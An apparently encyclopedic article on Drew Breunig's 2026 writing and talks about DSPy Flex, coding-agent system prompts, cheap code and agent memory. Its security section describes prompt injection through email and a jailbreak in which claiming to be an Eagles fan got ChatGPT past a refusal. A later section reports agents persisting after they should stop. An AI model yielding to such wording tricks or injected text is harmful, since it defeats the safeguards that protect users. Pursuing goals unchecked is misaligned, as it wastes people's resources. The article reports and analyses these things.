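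An intern at Cmpnd implemented Flex, which DSPy's developers released with version 3.3 in August 2026. Earlier optimizers changed a program's prompts but not its structure, while Flex lets an optimizer called GEPA rewrite the program's code as well. DSPy's *Flex* explains the process. The program starts as a single call to a model. GEPA gives another model the current code and a batch of failed examples, and prompts it to write a complete new version. GEPA then tests that version and keeps it if it improves on earlier ones. The generated code runs in a sandbox, which limits the damage bad code can do, and a version that crashes gets a failing score.

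One example in DSPy's documentation is a program that reads an invoice for two widgets at $3.50 each plus $1 for shipping. Flex can use the model to extract the quantities and prices, and ordinary code to calculate the total. Developers can encourage this by subtracting a penalty in the metric for each model call. With the documentation's penalty of 0.15, a correct answer scores 0.85 with one model call and 1 with none. A wrong answer scores 0.

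Breunig tried Flex on the restaurant problem, this time including each place's coordinates. He reported the results in MLOps Community's *The Winchester Mystery House Problem in AI Development* (2026), an interview posted on 24 August.

| Version | Accuracy | Cost per 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 90% | $1 |
| GEPA, prompt only | 92.5% | Almost $3 |
| GEPA with Flex | 95% | "Less", with no figure |

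The rewritten prompt cost more because it was much longer. With Flex, the program handled 75% of comparisons in code, without calling the model. If each of the remaining 25% needed one call at the price of the longer prompt, 1,000 records would cost about 75 cents.

Flex halved the errors in this test. But the test covered a single task, which Breunig had used for demonstrations before, and he was presenting his own company's work. He didn't name the model or say how many pairs he tested. The program Flex produced also resembles the one he built by hand in 2024, in which simple rules matched 76% of the businesses and a slower method handled the rest.

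That resemblance bears on Huber's objection. With Flex, a model can work out how to divide a task, which Breunig had earlier advised developers to do themselves. Developers still have to declare the task, provide the examples and decide what counts as a good answer. They can also read the resulting code, so they keep some of the control he was defending.

### His talks

Breunig's June 2025 summit talk brought his work on DSPy to a wider audience. Willison, who had struggled to understand the framework, called the talk the clearest explanation of it he had seen. Breunig also turned his essays on long contexts into a 30-minute talk for O'Reilly's online event *AI Superstream*.

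In 2026, he spoke at the MLOps Community's conference about a software library he had published that January as an experiment, with a specification and a set of tests but no code. Users who had an agent write the code found places where the specification and tests disagreed. He concluded that a specification isn't finished until someone has implemented it, and that developers should publish the code too.

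By August, he had given a talk on prompt debt at Foo Camp, O'Reilly's invitation-only gathering, and repeated it for an online audience. He showed an invented customer-support prompt that someone could write in ten seconds, then a version from a few weeks later with an instruction in capitals that refund requests are not billing. When a listener asked how to measure the problem, Breunig suggested counting how many people had edited each prompt and looking for prompts that nobody had touched in a year. Another asked whether DSPy hides too much for developers to find faults. He acknowledged that any framework reduces flexibility somewhat, and said that DSPy is meant to keep the task definition stable while the methods underneath change.

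QCon San Francisco scheduled his 50-minute talk on prompt debt for 18 November 2026, in a series of sessions on agent architecture. The conference's early listing, *Avoiding Prompt Debt* (2026), had no abstract. Such announcements are evidence of his plans, which he may have changed before the session.

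## His 2026 writing on model behavior, cheap code and security

Since at least May 2025, when he wrote about the prompt for Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Breunig has studied the prompts that AI companies write for their own products. In 2026, he compared the prompts of several coding agents, used them as evidence of how the companies train their models, and made an argument about who those models suit.

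### Six coding agents compared

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a product's makers put before anything the user writes. In *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior*, Breunig (2026) and Srihari Sriraman of the software company nilenso compared the prompts of six coding agents: Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, OpenHands and Kimi CLI. They used prompts that people had extracted from the products. Many agents assemble their prompts from snippets to suit the task, so each text shows only what the model received in one session. They thought the texts were representative enough because extraction gave consistent results.

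Products that do the same job had very different prompts. Those for Claude Code and OpenHands were less than half as long as those for Codex and Gemini. Cursor's developers devoted over a third of their GPT-5 prompt to personality and steering. Kimi's developers wrote the shortest prompt and included no guidance on workflow.

But some instructions recurred. Four of the companies told their models not to fill code with needless comments. Several urged them to make tool calls in parallel, and Cursor's developers wrote that instruction in capitals. Breunig calls this "fighting the weights", after the numbers a model learns in training. He and Sriraman thought the models had probably learned from examples of agents using one tool at a time.

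The prompts are good evidence of what the companies wanted to change, but weaker evidence of why the models behaved as they did. Sriraman's follow-up, nilenso's *How System Prompts Reveal Model Biases* (2026), calls such inferences about training "conjectures". Repetition can also come from careless editing. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026) points out that small fixes pile up in a prompt, and that newcomers have to guess what the undocumented ones were for.

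Breunig and Sriraman also tested whether the prompts matter. They had Claude Opus 4.5 attempt programming problems from the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro in the Claude Code harness, once with Claude Code's prompt and once with Codex's. With the Codex prompt, the agent read the documentation and then wrote its solution in one pass. With Claude Code's, it tried something, saw what broke and fixed it.

They concluded that the model sets a ceiling on performance and that "the system prompt determines whether this peak is reached". Their test doesn't support the claim about the prompt, because every combination of model and prompt solved the problems they reported on. They showed that a prompt changes how an agent works, but not that it changes how well the agent performs. They also didn't measure how much of the difference between the products comes from prompts and how much from training.

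### Instructions that come and go

The February study included a chart of the length of Claude Code's prompt, which rose and fell as new models arrived but trended upward. By August, Breunig was describing a regular cycle to MLOps Community. A new model starts with a shorter prompt, which grows as users run into bad behavior and the product team adds fixes. Meanwhile, the company trains those fixes into the next model, so it can leave them out of that model's prompt.

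He said the training step involved some "guessing", though he thought the evidence supported it. Outsiders can compare prompts, but they can't see what a company trained on.

His most detailed evidence comes from prompts for the Claude chatbot, not Claude Code. In September 2026, Breunig charted nine instructions across four versions of Anthropic's Opus model.

| Instruction | Opus versions whose prompt included it |
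|---|---|
| Don't write gestures between asterisks | 4.6, 4.7 |
| Don't use emojis | 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 |
| Search before answering | 4.7, 4.8 |
| Avoid lists and bullets | 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 |
| Avoid reflective listening | 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 |
| Don't cite the knowledge cutoff | 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 |
| Avoid "honestly" | 4.6, 4.8, 5 |
| Avoid "straightforward" | 4.6, 5 |
| Avoid "actually" | 4.8 |

Seven of the nine were gone by Opus 5. Breunig attributes this to Anthropic training out many of these behaviors, and says "honestly" and "straightforward" came back because the training didn't last. That fits the chart, but he had looked for guidance that was added and later removed, so the chart can't show how much of the whole prompt follows the pattern.

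A company may also drop an instruction because it no longer wants the result. The rule on bullets seems to be an example. Anthropic's prompt for another of its models, Claude Fable 5, included an instruction to avoid them in most writing. Breunig thought this was partly why the model wrote so badly, packing curt points into dense paragraphs. Anthropic relaxed the rule in Fable 5.1. If Breunig is right about the harm, Anthropic did so because it was a poor rule, and training may have had nothing to do with the change.

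### Appliances and infrastructure

If companies do train their models to use their own harnesses, developers who build different ones have a problem. Breunig's main example is Pi, an open-source harness by Mario Zechner. According to Tim O'Reilly, models running in Pi kept making Claude Code's tool calls, and Zechner had to keep correcting them.

Breunig sees three ways for a developer to deal with this: add instructions to the prompt, have the harness catch the bad call and retry, or rename the tools to match what the model expects. The programmer Steve Yegge took the third approach, adding aliases to his tools for whatever names the models used. It works, but developers then have to design their software around the AI company's product.

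He calls such models "appliances", suited to one way of working, and says developers need infrastructure they can build on. He thinks the companies are giving up diversity for reliability. He also thinks writing suffers because post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model follows instructions and uses tools, now concentrates on code, mathematics and agent tasks. He thinks Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote better than Fable does, and GPT-4o better than GPT-5. He doubts that one model can be very good at both code and prose.

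Breunig told O'Reilly that the companies are "cornered rather than greedy". Their products open with an empty text box, which has to work both for his neighbor, who can't write code and wants a website listing summer camps, and for an engineer with a hundred pages of instructions. A consumer researcher for an image-generation company told him that nine in ten users, when they could ask for any picture, typed something like "a cat". The company can't make those people write better prompts, so it improves what they get by default. Everyone then gets similar results, including people who knew what to ask for. Breunig says this is why cafes in different countries now put up the same style of AI-made flyer.

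O'Reilly is harsher, comparing the AI companies to Netscape and Microsoft, which raced in the 1990s to build every feature into their web servers. Apache remained a plain server that others could extend, and developers built on it instead. O'Reilly predicts that the AI companies are making the same mistake. Breunig says that if everyone had a different harness, no company could train its model to fit them all, so models would need to be more adaptable. He already uses the Chinese models Kimi and GLM for some of his work because they "fight" him less, which is one reason he wants models with downloadable weights to survive.

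Zechner's trouble with Pi is good evidence that training a model for one harness can make it perform worse in another. Breunig's larger claim that models are getting worse as infrastructure rests on his own impressions and those of a few developers he knows. His comparison of six research agents is evidence against it. Plain calls to a model performed well, and he credited trained-in tool use, so developers outside the companies benefit from that training too. His company sells to people who build their own AI applications, the group he thinks is losing out. He still uses Claude Code as his default coding tool.

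He made a more sweeping version of the argument in the December 2025 Chroma interview. Explaining why plain tool calls work, he said "the labs have given up on" general intelligence, since they were training particular tool calls into their models. He had said earlier that he didn't want AGI himself, only good performance on tasks he defines.

Breunig's remark is wrong about at least one of the companies' founders if it is read as a statement of what they are aiming for. In October 2026, The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. But Breunig was talking about training methods, and a company can train a model on specific tools while expecting its abilities to keep broadening. His remark is more useful as a description of post-training than as a forecast.

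### The Winchester Mystery House

Yegge also appears in Breunig's best-known essay of 2026, as an example of what programmers do when code costs almost nothing. The essay, *Our era of sprawling, idiosyncratic tooling* (Breunig, 2026), starts from Eric Raymond's "The Cathedral and the Bazaar", a late-1990s essay on two ways of making software. In the cathedral model a small group plans the software carefully, while the bazaar model is open to anyone and relies on its many users to find the bugs. Breunig describes the cathedral as closed-source, but Raymond was contrasting Linux with GNU, another free software project, as Loyola University Chicago's *The Cathedral and The Bazaar* explains.

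The mistake doesn't affect Breunig's argument, which is about feedback. The internet made the bazaar possible by making it easy for strangers to report problems and coordinate repairs. Coding agents have made writing code faster, but testing it with users or getting someone to review it takes as long as before. The only feedback that keeps up with an agent is the programmer's own, so programmers build tools for themselves.

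He compares the result to the San Jose house that Sarah Winchester, heir to the Winchester rifle fortune, kept building and rebuilding to her own taste. At its largest it had about 500 rooms. He rejects the legend that she built it for ghosts, and thinks she liked architecture and had the money. Software made this way suits its owner perfectly, but it sprawls because code is so easy to produce that nobody has a reason to prune it. It also usually lacks documentation, so outsiders can't make sense of it. Breunig's examples include Gastown, Yegge's system for running coding agents, and Jeffrey Emanuel's set of rewrites to replace widely used software such as SQLite and Redis. Breunig admitted to MLOps Community that he builds software this way too.

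To show how cheap code has become, Breunig cites data on public GitHub commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. Commits attributed to Claude Code added about 1,000 net lines each, while the creator of the Redis database once calculated that he had averaged about 29 lines a day over ten years. Breunig puts the gap between Claude and a human programmer at about two orders of magnitude. The comparison is rough because it sets one commit against one day's work, and the programmer's figure counts only code that survived ten years of rewriting.

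Cheap code still costs money. In August, Breunig said that Yegge was spending almost $100,000 a month on tokens to build an online game whose main user was Yegge himself. Breunig has also repeated a line from Malte Ubl, the chief technology officer of Vercel, that AI-written code is "free as in puppies", meaning that it costs nothing to acquire but its owner has to maintain it for years.

Shared projects still have many people to give feedback, but agents now send changes faster than volunteers can review them. OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, had 1,173 proposed changes waiting when Breunig wrote. GitHub added a setting that lets a project refuse outside contributions. Breunig thought that good contributions were increasing too, but that they were hard to find among the bad ones. He expected personal tools and shared projects to coexist, but thought maintainers lacked a way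 to sort through all the contributions.

His own library without code illustrates the argument, since it was other users who found the conflicts between its specification and its tests.

### Security

Text has become so easy to produce that one project has already dropped a security measure. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who reported flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments after so many poor submissions arrived that they used up the reviewers' time.

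In the essay, Breunig advises leaving security to others. Winchester had stained glass made to her own designs but bought her plumbing ready-made. Similarly, he thinks programmers should build the parts they enjoy, but share or pay specialists for those that are dull, difficult or have "disastrous failure modes". He again cites OpenClaw, whose early users embraced its flexibility, "security and data protections be damned". Its developers and community have been adding fixes ever since, and Nvidia released a security-focused version.

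This is sensible, but a programmer still can't tell from it where shared infrastructure ends. OpenClaw was itself shared infrastructure, and many people adopted it before the fixes arrived.

Breunig himself takes some precautions and skips others. He runs Claude Code with its permission checks turned off, so it acts without asking for approval. He chose a hosting company for open models partly because it agrees not to keep his data or train on it. His personal agent runs on a separate small computer, which he described as a kind of sandbox. That limits the damage to his main machine, but the agent also sorts his email and has access to several of his accounts. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone hides hostile instructions in text that a model will read, and running it on a separate computer doesn't stop a malicious email from reaching it.

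He has also described how easily wording can defeat a model's safeguards. In a paper, Victoria Li, Yida Chen and Naomi Saphra found that a model was more likely to explain how to import a plant illegally if the user claimed to support the Philadelphia Eagles, an American football team. Breunig told O'Reilly that he tried this when ChatGPT refused to generate a likeness of someone. After he told it he was an Eagles fan, it produced the picture, with an Eagles mug in the person's hand. This matches the paper's finding, though a second attempt might have worked without the claim.

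### Agents that don't stop

By October 2026, Breunig was writing about agents that keep going when they should stop. AI companies train models to be persistent because a coding agent that gives up easily isn't much use, but he called persistence "a double-edged sword". He calls the resulting failure context inertia, in which a model commits to an idea or a goal in its context and keeps pursuing it after the evidence shows it should change course.

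His examples come from long unattended runs. Anthropic described an agent that spent hours debugging the versions of its software packages when the fault was elsewhere. Anthropic's remedy was to stop each agent after a fixed time, 90 minutes in one experiment, and have it write a short note. A new agent then took over with the files and the note but none of the history. A team led by Shangyin Tan at Berkeley tried something similar on agents that had stopped making progress on optimization problems. After the researchers cleared their history, agents improved by 4.5% to 9.2% over their next 30 attempts. Agents that kept their history improved by less than 2% and cost up to twice as much.

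Breunig treats these cases as a waste of time and money, and he advises clearing the context and starting again. He doesn't think the problem is permanent, since companies could train models to notice when they are stuck. He also quotes Willison's description of Fable as "relentlessly proactive". The newest post on Breunig's website is titled "Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage".

### Memory and engagement

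Breunig found that Anthropic had removed a passage from Claude's prompt between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The passage said that Claude doesn't want to encourage over-reliance or continued engagement, and that it never asks a person to keep talking. The deletion bears on his worry, which comes from his years in advertising technology, that companies will use chatbots' memory to raise engagement.

Breunig wrote that he would love to see the data behind the decision. He thought that at best the instruction had been ending conversations too abruptly, and at worst it had reduced use of the product. His account of how prompts change suggests that Anthropic may instead have trained the behavior into the model and no longer needed the instruction, though he didn't raise this possibility. The prompt alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so the deletion isn't evidence that Anthropic is now pursuing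 engagement.

Other changes to the same prompt made it stricter or more precise. Anthropic added an instruction never to tell people that self-harm helps them, even if they say it does. It also expanded its definition of sensitive financial information, which covers salaries and account balances but not rent payments or savings goals, which Claude may store. Breunig took the extra detail as a sign that people were bringing such matters to Claude often enough to cause mistakes.

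He expects memory to cause trouble even where nobody is trying to hold a user's attention. After running his personal agent for six months, he found that the skills it had written for itself (saved instructions for recurring tasks) could get worse over time. The agent would solve a problem one way, later solve a similar one differently, and keep both sets of instructions. He predicts that such conflicts will be the next big problem in managing context and that agents will need some form of "strategic forgetting", which he says nobody has worked out yet.
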